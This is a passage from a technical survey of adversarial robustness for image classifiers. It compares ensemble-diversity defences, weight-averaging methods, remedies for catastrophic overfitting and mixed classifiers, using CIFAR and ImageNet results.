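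Smoothness limits how much an attack on one member can affect another. Suppose a perturbation of length r is perpendicular to the second member's gradient, and that gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. The perturbation can then raise the second member's loss by at most ½βr². For r = 0.5, the limit is 1.25 if β is 10 and 0.125 if β is 1. This limit doesn't apply if the attacker chooses a compromise direction that raises both losses, as in the two-number example.

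Yang and colleagues' method, DVERGE, compares the fragile features themselves. It takes two training pictures, say a dog x and a ship xₛ, and perturbs the ship until one of member i's hidden layers responds as it would to the dog:

x′ᵢ = argmin over z of ‖ fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(x) ‖², with z within ε of xₛ

Here fᵢ is the output of that layer. To a person, x′ᵢ still looks like a ship. If another member gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for this picture, its loss on that label is 0.11, and the two members share the weakness. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and it does not share the first member's weakness.

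DVERGE starts with ordinary trained networks. For each member, it alters pictures to fool that member, then trains the other members to label them correctly, for example to label an altered picture of a ship "ship". Members never train on pictures made to fool themselves, so each can keep fragile features of its own. The training pictures are altered within a budget of 0.05 to 0.07, about twice the usual attack budget. Training three members took 10.5 hours, compared with 11.5 for adversarial training and 1 hour for ordinary training.

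### Transferred and direct attacks

Yang and colleagues tested ADP, GAL and DVERGE on CIFAR-10. For the transferred attacks, they made 30 adversarial versions of each picture against ordinary ensembles, and counted the picture as right only if the tested ensemble classified all 30 correctly. The direct attack was PGD on the ensemble itself, with 50 steps and five random starts. These are the results for eight ResNet-20s:

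| Training method | Clean | Transferred, 0.03 | Direct, 0.01 | Direct, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

The three diversity methods lower clean accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, but none gives much protection against a direct attack at the usual budget.

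ADP had looked much better in its original tests. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy for three members under ten-step PGD at 0.01, while Yang and colleagues measured 9.3%. Most of the original gain came from the entropy term, which makes the ensemble less confident. At a budget of 0.02, an ordinary ensemble had 6.6% accuracy, the entropy term alone raised this to 26.8%, and adding the diversity term raised it to 30.4%. Under the strongest version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses raw scores instead of probabilities, the entropy term alone added only 0.4 points, which suggests that it mainly interfered with PGD's loss. In Yang and colleagues' tests at 0.02, eight ADP members had higher accuracy under the direct attack (4.9%) than under the transferred one (0.4%), which is a sign of gradient masking.

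DVERGE is the best test of the argument, because it greatly reduced the transfer of adversarial examples between members. In an ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another at a perturbation budget of 0.03. With ADP the figure was 60% to 70%, and with GAL it was over 80% for one pair. Yet a direct PGD attack on the three-member DVERGE ensemble at the same budget reduced its accuracy to 2.2%.

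The measured benefit is close to the rough calculation above. Eight ordinary members had 2.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, and eight DVERGE members had 2.8% at 0.04, so diversity roughly quadrupled the budget the attacker needed to cut accuracy to that level. The close match is partly luck, since real networks aren't linear and DVERGE also makes each member somewhat more robust.

DVERGE's resistance to transferred attacks is more useful in practice, because many attackers can't see a network's weights. But this resistance depends on how the attacker trains the substitute networks. When Yang and colleagues used substitutes trained with DVERGE, accuracy at 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%. Low transfer between members was also hard to achieve in larger ensembles. In a five-member ensemble trained at a budget of 0.07, 79% of the examples made against the second member also fooled the fourth.

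### Attacking members that disagree

Even the direct-attack results above probably overstate robustness, because the members' gradients can partly cancel, as they did in PGD attacks on randomised ensembles. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, find that averaging softmax probabilities can also easily leave an attack with little useful gradient.

At each step, their attack, also called MORA, estimates how easy each member is to attack, based on how strongly the ensemble's output depends on that member's output. It then reweights the members' gradients accordingly and follows them.

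MORA can fool an ensemble without fooling most of its members. Suppose an ensemble averages raw scores, and seven of its eight members score the right class 1 higher than the nearest wrong class. If the eighth scores that wrong class 8 higher than the right one, the average puts the wrong class ahead by 1/8. Yu and colleagues found that MORA could fool ADP, GAL and DVERGE ensembles while most of their members still classified the input correctly.

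The MORA attack reduced most of the ensemble defences it was tested on to 0% or nearly 0% accuracy, with a perturbation budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. These are about two thirds and one third of the usual budget. The attack worked on ensembles that averaged probabilities, averaged raw scores or took a majority vote.

Early work gave researchers reason to doubt that combining weak defences would produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) attacked three combined defences. Two had components designed to complement each other, and the third combined three independent defences. Attacks adapted to the defence defeated every component and every combination with small perturbations. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) reached a similar conclusion outside image classification. It tested 12 detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam,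 and found that combining models didn't guarantee more robustness against adaptive attackers.

### Training one network on other networks' adversarial examples

"Ensemble adversarial training" often refers to training a single network on adversarial examples made against several others, rather than training diverse ensemble members. Tramèr and colleagues introduced the term in this sense in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a procedure that first trains several reference networks and keeps them fixed, then makes one-step FGSM examples against each of them and trains the new network on these examples. One-step examples transfer well between networks, so they are likely to fool the new network too and can approximate its own worst-case examples. Only the new network is used for predictions.

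This makes training faster because the trainer doesn't have to attack the new network. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the resulting network is slightly less accurate than with standard adversarial training. An attack that takes a random step before the FGSM step can still fool the network.

The method does work well against transferred attacks. Kariyappa and Qureshi used a version of it to train all five members of an ensemble, and compared this with GAL. The table gives accuracy under the strongest of five transferred attacks on CIFAR-10:

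| Five ResNet-20s | Clean | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Tramèr and colleagues' training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

Training on another network's adversarial examples gave more protection than GAL and lowered clean accuracy by 1 point instead of 5. Adding GAL helped further, especially at the larger perturbation budget, but lowered clean accuracy by another 3 points. Kariyappa and Qureshi didn't test direct attacks.

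In *Ensemble-in-One*, Cai, Ning and colleagues (2023) use DVERGE but keep only one network at the end. They make two copies of every convolutional layer and switch between them at random. A ResNet-20 has 19 such layers, so there are 2¹⁹ (524,288) possible paths through the network. At each training step, they pick three paths at random, make DVERGE's misleading pictures against each, and train the other two on them. After training, they keep only one path and train it for about five more passes on clean pictures.

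The finished network takes no more computation than an ordinary one, and training took 10.9 hours, compared with 49.3 for DVERGE with eight members. On CIFAR-10, it had 88.3% clean accuracy and 75.4% accuracy under transferred attacks at 8/255. The gain comes mostly from adversarial training in a broad sense, as their step-by-step comparison indicates:

| Training | Clean | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
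| Ordinary | 91.2% | 0% |
| One network trained on misleading pictures made against itself | 84.7% | 69.8% |
| The same, with random paths | 87.3% | 70.3% |
| Each path trained on pictures made against other paths | 88.3% | 75.4% |

A single network, which has no other members to differ from, already scored 69.8%. Learning from other paths added about 5 points of robustness to transferred attacks and 1 point of clean accuracy, and random switching added another 2.6 points of clean accuracy.

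Ensemble-in-One also scored higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-100, with 65.5% clean accuracy and 51.7% accuracy under transferred attacks, against 61.6% and 49.7% for adversarial training at a budget of 0.01. But Cai and colleagues compare the two methods' robustness only under transferred attacks. A network trained on examples made against other networks should do well on that test but may still be much easier to fool with attacks made directly against it.

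### What diversity adds to adversarial training

Several of these researchers also combined their methods with adversarial training. Pang and colleagues found that ADP raised the accuracy of an ensemble of three adversarially trained networks from 32.8% to 36.2% under ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.02. Their baseline was weak, though, since Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained ensemble of three ResNet-20s kept 59.2% accuracy under a stronger attack at the same budget.

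Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under direct attack. With eight members, clean accuracy rose from 79.4% to 85.0%, while accuracy under direct attack at a budget of 0.03 fell from 48.9% to 40.8%. With three members, clean accuracy rose by 4.2 points and accuracy under direct attack fell by 4.1. This trade-off is only slightly better than the one Liu and Zhao got by training one network at a smaller budget. DVERGE has a greater advantage under transferred attacks, where the combination was 1.9 points more accurate than adversarial training alone.

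TRS results depend heavily on the training. Deng and Mu measured 83.2% clean accuracy and 9.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for eight members. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, measured 80.4% and 39.1% for three members that also had adversarial training. The adversarial training probably explains most of the difference.

Li and colleagues trained three ResNet-20s with each diversity method and adversarial training. They also trained three with adversarial training alone, using attacks on the ensemble's averaged prediction. Their own method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training, has two weights, λ and μ. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 0.031:

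| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| Adversarial training alone | 85.51% | 56.36% | not given |
| Collaborative, λ = 5, μ = 1 | 89.14% | 52.07% | 46.74% |
| Collaborative, λ = 1, μ = 5 | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

The ensemble with no diversity penalty beat all four diversity methods on both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD attack. The comparison is confounded because ADP, GAL and TRS used a different optimiser and DVERGE attacked each member separately. Still, it provides no evidence that diversity penalties add robustness once the members have good adversarial training.

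Li and colleagues' figures for adversarial training alone are also surprisingly high for such small networks. Yang and colleagues got 77.2% clean accuracy and 48.2% under PGD from three adversarially trained ResNet-20s. Even the five much larger ResNet-18s trained jointly in the margin-boosting experiments did worse than Li and colleagues' three networks. Comparisons within Li and colleagues' table are therefore safer than comparisons with other papers.

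### Sharing out the hard pictures

Deng and Mu's theorem about pairs of similar pictures suggests a more limited role for diversity. A network counts as confidently right about a picture if it gives the right class a probability of at least 0.5 + 1/J. J is a number above 2 that also sets how close the pictures in a pair must be.

With J = 4, the threshold is 0.75. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 for picture A and 0.4 for picture B. If a second network does the reverse, the average is 0.6 for both pictures, so the ensemble classifies both correctly while each network alone gets only one right. If both networks misclassify picture B, the ensemble does too.

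The theorem also assumes limits on the networks' weights and on the curvature of their loss. It compares two fully connected networks with a single network of the same kind, not with a larger one.

The iGAT training method is meant to keep each ensemble member good at different hard images. It starts from an ensemble trained by another method, attacks the ensemble as a whole, and assigns each resulting adversarial example to one member for training. The assignment is random but favours members that already do well on the example. With eight members, the one that does best on an example receives it about half the time, and the second best about a quarter of the time.

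When the ensemble is wrong, a further penalty lowers the highest probability that any member gives to any class. Deng and Mu intend it to weaken the most confident mistake, but their formula can also penalise a member that is confidently right. For example, if three members assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.2 to the right class in a two-class problem, the ensemble is wrong and the penalty lowers the 0.95.

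They tested iGAT with eight ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10:

| Starting method | Clean, before / after | AutoAttack, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 82.1% / 85.0% | 35.5% / 40.4% |
| DVERGE | 85.1% / 85.5% | 39.2% / 39.5% |

The gains for ADP are substantial, but those for DVERGE are tiny. Deng and Mu's headline improvement of up to 17% is a relative gain, from 39.6% to 46.3% under PGD. The improved eight-member ensemble is hardly more robust than the single adversarially trained ResNet-20 that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested.

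How iGAT assigns pictures to ensemble members seems to affect robustness. With ADP as the starting point, accuracy under PGD was 46.3% with the standard rule, 42.6% with random assignment and 41.3% when the assignment favoured the members that did worst. Removing the penalty for confident mistakes lowered accuracy to 42.3%.

### Training members to break ties

Li and colleagues' collaborative method doesn't try to make the members different. It looks for pictures on which two members disagree, because the third member then decides the answer, and trains the third member harder on those. If h_b and h_c are the probabilities that members b and c give to the right class of the attacked picture x̃, member a has the penalty

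e^(μ·|h_b − h_c|) · |f_a(x̃) − f_a(x)|²

The squared term penalizes changes in member a's prediction under attack, much as TRADES does. If μ is 5, the multiplier is e³, or about 20, when the other two members give 0.9 and 0.3, and 1 when both give 0.6. A similar penalty, with λ in place of μ, pulls member a's prediction on the clean picture towards the right label. The full loss adds λ times the clean penalty and μ times the attack penalty to the usual cross-entropy.

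The two weights, λ and μ, let the trainer trade clean accuracy against accuracy under attack. A large λ gives 89.14% clean accuracy and 46.74% under AutoAttack, while a large μ gives 85.74% and 51.75%. On CIFAR-100, a large λ gives 63.9% and 24.2%, and a large μ gives 59.9% and 27.7%. Compared with adversarial training alone, the setting with the highest clean accuracy gains 3.6 points on clean images but loses 4.3 points under PGD.

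With λ = 1 and μ = 5, the method does slightly better than adversarial training alone on clean accuracy and 2.9 points better under PGD. Most of that gain doesn't depend on the members' disagreement. With the same penalties but no multiplier, the ensemble had 85.32% clean accuracy and 58.43% under PGD, so the multiplier added 0.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.8 points under PGD. Part of the gain under PGD may also not be real robustness, because raising μ from 2 to 6 with λ at 1 increased accuracy under PGD but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack.

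## Averaging weights instead of predictions

A full ensemble runs every member on every picture. Averaging the weights of several networks instead gives a single network that needs no more computation per prediction than any one of them. The networks usually come from different moments in one training run, so training takes hardly any longer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average*, proposed this as a lower-compute substitute for an adversarially trained ensemble. It also avoids a dilemma they found in training ensembles, where attacks made against individual members are too weak against the ensemble, but attacks made against the ensemble leave the members weaker.

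### Two kinds of average

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) counts every saved checkpoint equally. If the average already covers n checkpoints, a new one with weights θ changes it to

θ_SWA ← (n·θ_SWA + θ) / (n + 1)

An exponential moving average (EMA) favours recent weights. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) gives the update, which training applies after every step with a decay rate τ just below 1:

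θ′ ← τ·θ′ + (1 − τ)·θ

Suppose the average of one weight is 0.50 and its latest value is 0.60. With four earlier checkpoints, SWA moves the average to 0.52, while an EMA with τ = 0.999 moves it only to 0.5001. But the EMA updates far more often. At that decay rate, half of the average comes from the last 693 steps, which is just under two passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

Researchers often call both methods SWA. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022), for example, describes SWA as a moving average with a decay rate of 0.995. In the basic form of both methods, training always continues from the latest weights, so the average doesn't affect it.

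### When one network can replace several

A Taylor expansion shows when averaging weights gives nearly the same result as averaging predictions. Let θ̄ be the average of K sets of weights, and expand each network's output around it:

f(x; θₖ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + J·(θₖ − θ̄) + ½·(θₖ − θ̄)ᵀ H (θₖ − θ̄)

J contains the first derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and H the second derivatives. The differences θₖ − θ̄ add up to zero, so the middle term disappears when one averages over the K networks:

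(1/K)·Σ f(x; θₖ) − f(x; θ̄) ≈ (1/2K)·Σ (θₖ − θ̄)ᵀ H (θₖ − θ̄)

The error therefore grows with the square of the distance between the networks. If a network has a single weight w and outputs w², weights of 0.9 and 1.1 give an average output of 1.01, while the averaged weight gives 1.00, an error of 0.01. Weights of 0 and 2 are ten times as far apart and give an average output of 2, while the averaged weight again gives 1, so the error is a hundred times as large. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of this form for networks whose curvature is limited near the average.

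Networks trained from different random starting weights are usually too far apart for averaging their weights to work. One reason is that swapping two hidden neurons, with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged but changes its weights a lot. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.) Its input weights are 1 and −1, and so are its output weights. Swapping the neurons makes both pairs −1 and 1, and the output is still x. But averaging the weights of these two networks gives a network whose weights are all zero, which outputs 0 for every input, while averaging their predictions gives x. One therefore can't expect to replace Saligrama and Leclerc's eight separately trained networks with a single network just by averaging their weights.

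Checkpoints from a single run have more similar weights, but their predictions are also more similar, so averaging should cancel less of their variation. If the outputs of five members have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces the variance by only 8%, according to the earlier formula. Weight averaging can still help by finding weights that work better than those of any checkpoint in the run.

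### Checkpoints as rough posterior samples

If the learning rate stays high enough, gradient descent on small batches keeps moving the weights around a region of low loss, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Under some assumptions, these weights resemble samples from the posterior near that region, and their average estimates the posterior's mean there.

SWAG (SWA-Gaussian) turns weight averaging into a Bayesian method. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the checkpoints, with the SWA weights as the mean and a spread estimated from how much the checkpoints vary. If a weight is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at three checkpoints, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.08. SWAG also records the main directions in which many weights vary together, which a mean-field approximation ignores. To classify an image, it draws several networks from this distribution and averages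 their predictions.

Using only the averaged weights avoids sampling but provides no measure of how much the networks' predictions differ. Both versions describe only one region of the posterior, a limitation they share with Adv-BNN's single peak. They are also unlikely to be robust unless the checkpoints come from adversarial training, since even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave no useful robustness when the training images were clean. Other methods use statistics of the weights as a training penalty.

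### Robust overfitting

Weight averaging partly fixes robust overfitting, a problem in adversarial training. The loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling, while the loss on attacked test pictures eventually starts to rise (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*). The simplest remedy is to stop training early. *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work which found that stopping at the right time could match the gains from most of the recent improvements to adversarial training.

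However, early stopping often sacrifices clean accuracy. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy is frequently not the one with the best clean accuracy.

The usual explanation for why averaging helps is that it finds a flatter part of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights change the loss less. This matters because the loss on test images differs slightly from the loss on training images, so its minimum is at different weights. Suppose the training loss is 100w² in one valley and w² in another, and the test loss is the same but shifted by 0.1 in w. At the training minimum, the test loss is 1 in the steep valley and 0.01 in the flat one.

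*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that an averaged network had higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and kept it for about 25 passes through the data. The averaged network also reached about 50% under 40-step PGD early in training. Its robust accuracy can still decline later. In the experiments of *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, the averaged weights increasingly overfit after the learning rate dropped, because overfitted networks made up more and more of the average.

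An EMA should suffer more from this than an equal average because it emphasizes the latest checkpoints. *MEAT* (2024) reports this pattern and uses the median of each weight instead of the mean. If a weight has the values 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.90 at four checkpoints, the mean is 0.46 but the median is 0.315, so the unusual checkpoint has little effect on the median. Compared with standard adversarial training, using the median raised robustness by 8.19% at its best point and by 12.86% at the end of training.

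### How much averaging adds

Chen and colleagues combined weight averaging, which smooths a network's weights, with distillation, which smooths its outputs. In distillation, the network learns from another network's output probabilities as well as from the correct labels. They tested the combination on five datasets and used transferred attacks to check for gradient masking.

*Self-ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (Wang and Wang, 2022) keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss and changes only the averaging. Its method, SEAT, uses a moving average of the weights of networks from earlier in the training run as the final classifier. Wang and Wang reported considerably better robustness against several well-known attacks.

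Wang and Liu give AutoAttack results for a very similar recipe, PGD training with averaged weights, and for Chen and colleagues' combination. The table shows clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 82.9% / 46.7% | 56.6% / 25.0% |
| PGD training, averaged weights | 83.5% / 49.9% | 57.3% / 25.8% |
| Distillation and averaged weights | 84.1% / 49.8% | 57.2% / 25.7% |
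| ReBAT | 82.1% / 50.7% | 56.1% / 27.6% |

The first row is for a ResNet-18 and the others are for a close variant with its layers in a different order, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable. Averaging added about 3 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than 1 on CIFAR-100, with a small gain in clean accuracy on both. Adding distillation made almost no difference on this network, but on a WideResNet-34-10 it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 52.7% to 53.6% and left clean accuracy about the same.

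ReBAT combines weight averaging with a KL loss and a smaller drop in the learning rate, which it halves instead of dividing by ten. This improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by more than a point.

The gains are larger in the results collected in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), where weight averaging raises AutoAttack accuracy from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.4% to 26.9% on CIFAR-100. The averaged CIFAR-10 networks are about equally robust in the two papers, so most of the difference in gains comes from the baselines. Both papers select the best checkpoint before testing, so early stopping alone doesn't explain the gain.

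Chen and colleagues started averaging when the learning rate first dropped, which is when overfitting begins. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) warns that the benefit of averaging may depend strongly on this starting point and on the decay rate. It also reports that well-tuned distillation could reduce robust overfitting without averaging.

### Separate learners for clean and attacked pictures

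Averaging checkpoints mainly improves robustness. Generalist (Wang and Wang, 2023) uses weight averaging to recover clean accuracy as well. It trains two networks with the same architecture, one on PGD-attacked images and the other on clean ones. Each network can have its own learning rate and optimiser, which isn't possible when a single network trains on both kinds of image.

Call the two learners' weights θ₁ (attacked pictures) and θ₂ (clean pictures). After every training step, a third set of weights, the global learner, takes a moving average of their mixture:

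θ_g ← 0.999·θ_g + 0.001·(γ·θ₁ + (1 − γ)·θ₂)

The two learners train independently for the first 75 of 120 passes through the data. After that, both replace their weights with θ_g every five passes and continue training. Only the global learner is kept, so the final classifier is the same size as an ordinary network. The clean learner adds little training time because the other learner computes ten attack steps for every update.

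Handing the weights back keeps the learners close together, as the Taylor expansion requires, but doing it too often leaves them too little time to specialise. In Wang and colleagues' tests of a three-learner version, handing the weights back after every pass lowered clean accuracy, and waiting seven passes was slightly worse than waiting five. The best schedule for γ kept it at 1 until late in training and then lowered it to 0, so the clean learner entered the mixture only after it had learned its own task.

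The results below are for *Generalist++*, the extended version from October 2025. They again show clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.3% / 44.4% | 87.3% / 46.1% | 60.1% / 23.9% | 57.7% / 25.6% |
| Half-clean training | 87.3% / 40.1% | 89.3% / 44.8% | 60.9% / 19.2% | 63.8% / 23.0% |
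| TRADES, weight 1 | 87.9% / 40.3% | 87.2% / 49.8% | 60.2% / 23.2% | 61.5% / 21.6% |
| Generalist | 89.1% / 46.1% | 91.0% / 52.9% | 63.0% / 24.0% | 66.7% / 26.9% |

Generalist had higher clean accuracy than all three alternatives and at least matched their robustness. Its advantage over adversarial training was smaller on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255. A ResNet-50 trained with Generalist reached 65.5% clean accuracy and 35.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 64.0% and 35.0% for adversarial training.

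Some of the advantage comes from the moving average itself, which the baselines don't appear to have. Compared with Wang and Liu's averaged network, the small Generalist network is 5.6 points more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but 3.8 points less robust, which looks more like a different trade-off than an improvement. The larger Generalist network does better, matching the robustness of an averaged WideResNet-34-10 (52.9% against 52.7%) with 3.4 points more clean accuracy. The 9-point gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is harder to trust, because the wide baseline network was less accurate than the small one, which suggests that the wide one trained badly.

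### Where Generalist's gains come from

Wang and colleagues also tried two adversarial learners, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one against ℓ2 attacks, with no clean learner. On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 had 86.9% clean accuracy and 46.2% accuracy under the ℓ∞ AutoAttack, beating ordinary adversarial training on both. Replacing the ℓ2 learner with the clean learner raised clean accuracy by another 2.2 points and left ℓ∞ robustness about the same. Roughly half of Generalist's gain in clean accuracy therefore doesn't require a learner trained on clean images, although training against ℓ2 attacks may lower clean accuracy less than training against ℓ∞ attacks does.

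A version with all three learners had 88.0% clean accuracy, 43.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 63.4% under ℓ2 attacks. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks alone had 84.3%, 44.4% and 57.0%, respectively. The third learner thus greatly improved ℓ2 robustness but slightly reduced ℓ∞ robustness.

In further tests, Wang and colleagues gave each learner its own moving average before mixing. Averaging only the clean learner raised clean accuracy and lowered ℓ∞ robustness, while averaging only the ℓ∞ learner did the opposite. Averaging all the learners gave the best balance. Adam worked best for the clean learner, and gradient descent with momentum worked best for the adversarial ones. Wang and colleagues chose the mixing schedule and the five-pass interval on CIFAR-10 and reused them on the other datasets, so the gains there don't depend on tuning for each one.

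The theory supports weight averaging less strongly than the experiments do. One theorem bounds the global learner's error by the individual learners' errors, but it assumes that the loss is convex in the weights, which isn't true of deep networks. Without convexity, averaging can fail, as in the swapped-neuron example, where two perfect networks average to a useless one.

Another theorem is that combining learners doesn't make the result much more sensitive to a change in one training example. Its proof assumes that the change in the averaged prediction's loss is at most the average change in the members' losses. This assumption fails for cross-entropy. If one member always gives the right class a probability of 0.01, and a second member's probability drops from 1.0 to 0.9, the loss of the averaged prediction rises by 0.10, but the average of the members' losses rises by only 0.05. The Taylor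 bound on averaged weights doesn't depend on this assumption and still holds.

### Robust model soups

Generalist fixes the balance between clean and robust accuracy during training. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, let the user choose it afterwards. They start from one robust network, fine-tune copies of it for different threats, and combine the copies into a "soup":

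θ_soup = Σ wᵢ·θᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Starting all the copies from the same network keeps their weights close enough that they can be averaged. That network also has to be robust, since a few passes of fine-tuning don't work well from an ordinary one. Each copy needed ten further passes on CIFAR-10 and at most three on ImageNet, where the starting network was a vision transformer robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

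Varying the mix of that transformer and a copy fine-tuned on clean images moves clean and robust accuracy smoothly between the two networks' values. The user can therefore adjust the balance, as with the weight in TRADES, but without retraining. This doesn't show that a soup has a better trade-off than a network trained for the chosen balance.

Joint training was better when the threats were very different. Croce and colleagues combined networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes. They counted a picture as right only if the soup withstood all three attacks. The best soup managed this for 42.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 47.2% for a network that always trained on whichever attack caused the highest loss. (Wang and colleagues' "union" score is easier to do well on, because it is just the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results.)

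A soup can also be more robust than its ingredients. On CIFAR-10, the most robust mixture under ℓ∞ attacks was 90% of the original ℓ∞ network and 10% of the copy fine-tuned for ℓ2. On ImageNet, the best coefficient for the original network was greater than 1, which moves the soup away from the ℓ2 copy. A coefficient of 1.2, for example, would give 1.2 times the original weights minus 0.2 times the copy's. Croce and colleagues tested the soups with 40 steps of an automatic version of PGD, not the full AutoAttack suite, so small differences between soups may not hold under a stronger attack.

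### Returning to the average after a collapse

Single-step adversarial training takes much less computation than PGD training because it uses one FGSM step instead. But partway through training, a network can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks while remaining robust to the single-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In one of Pan's runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data.

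Averaging the weights doesn't reliably prevent this. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) found that the averaged network also collapses, because late in training almost all the checkpoints have done so. But Pan found that the average usually collapses later. Pan saved the current weights and their EMA every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, the current network's PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% and its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The average stayed at 44–46% under PGD throughout. (Pan first recomputed its batch-normalisation statistics. With the old ones, an averaged network did no better than chance.)

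Pan then tested networks along the straight line from the average to the current weights. After a collapse, PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Minimizing the single-step loss therefore does almost nothing to undo the change. Pan describes the collapse as a drift of the weights in a direction that hardly affects the training loss.

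The proposed fix measures PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out pictures after each pass. If it falls more than 8 points below its previous best, training resets the weights to the EMA and continues. Pan chose 8 because healthy runs never fell by more than 6.5 points, while the first bad pass of every collapse brought a fall of at least 9.6. Pan also tried a steady pull, which moved the weights a little towards the average every eight steps whenever the two networks' predictions differed enough. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

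| Method | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reset after an 8-point fall | 50.61% |
| Reset after a 10-point fall | 7.94% |
| Reset at pass 18, whatever the accuracy | 49.99% |
| Steady pull, strength 0.02, five runs | 50.1–50.5% in four runs, 7.14% in one |
| Steady pull, strength 0.05 | 8.15% |

The first three rows use the same random seed. The 10-point rule took effect one pass too late, when the average had also begun to drift.

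Pan concludes that a strong, constant pull destroys training because it also undoes useful changes. This is plausible, but only one run supports it. Two of four runs with no pull or reset collapsed to about 7.5%, so that run's 8.15% could be an ordinary collapse that the pull failed to prevent.

With the 8-point rule, all four CIFAR-10 runs stayed robust. They averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as multi-step training with averaged weights, and took about half the training time. Their clean accuracy was about 80%, so the method saves computation but doesn't recover clean accuracy.

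Only one of the four runs triggered a reset. Another run did not collapse or need a reset, even though its seed had collapsed without the rule, presumably because small differences between runs can change which ones collapse. Pan acknowledges that four successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the rule never triggered in the main runs, so the good results there come from the underlying training method, which penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and attacked images.

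That method also seems necessary for the reset to work. With plain FGSM training, the average drifts along with the weights, and resetting to it gave only 38.34% robust accuracy, while the steady pull gave 0%.

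## Mixing a standard network with a robust one

A mixed classifier takes a weighted average of the output probabilities from one standard network and one robust network, both already trained. The two networks can have different architectures and dissimilar weights, so the standard network can be the most accurate one available. Averaging the networks' weights can't combine such a pair, because it works only for networks with the same architecture and similar weights. Mixing outputs also avoids the new last layer that joining the networks' internal features would require.

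An attacker can make the standard network give almost any answer with near certainty, so the mixture can be robust only if the robust network's output can outweigh the standard network's.

### The margin condition

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, define the mixture as

p_mix(c) = (1 − α) · p_std(c) + α · p_rob(c)

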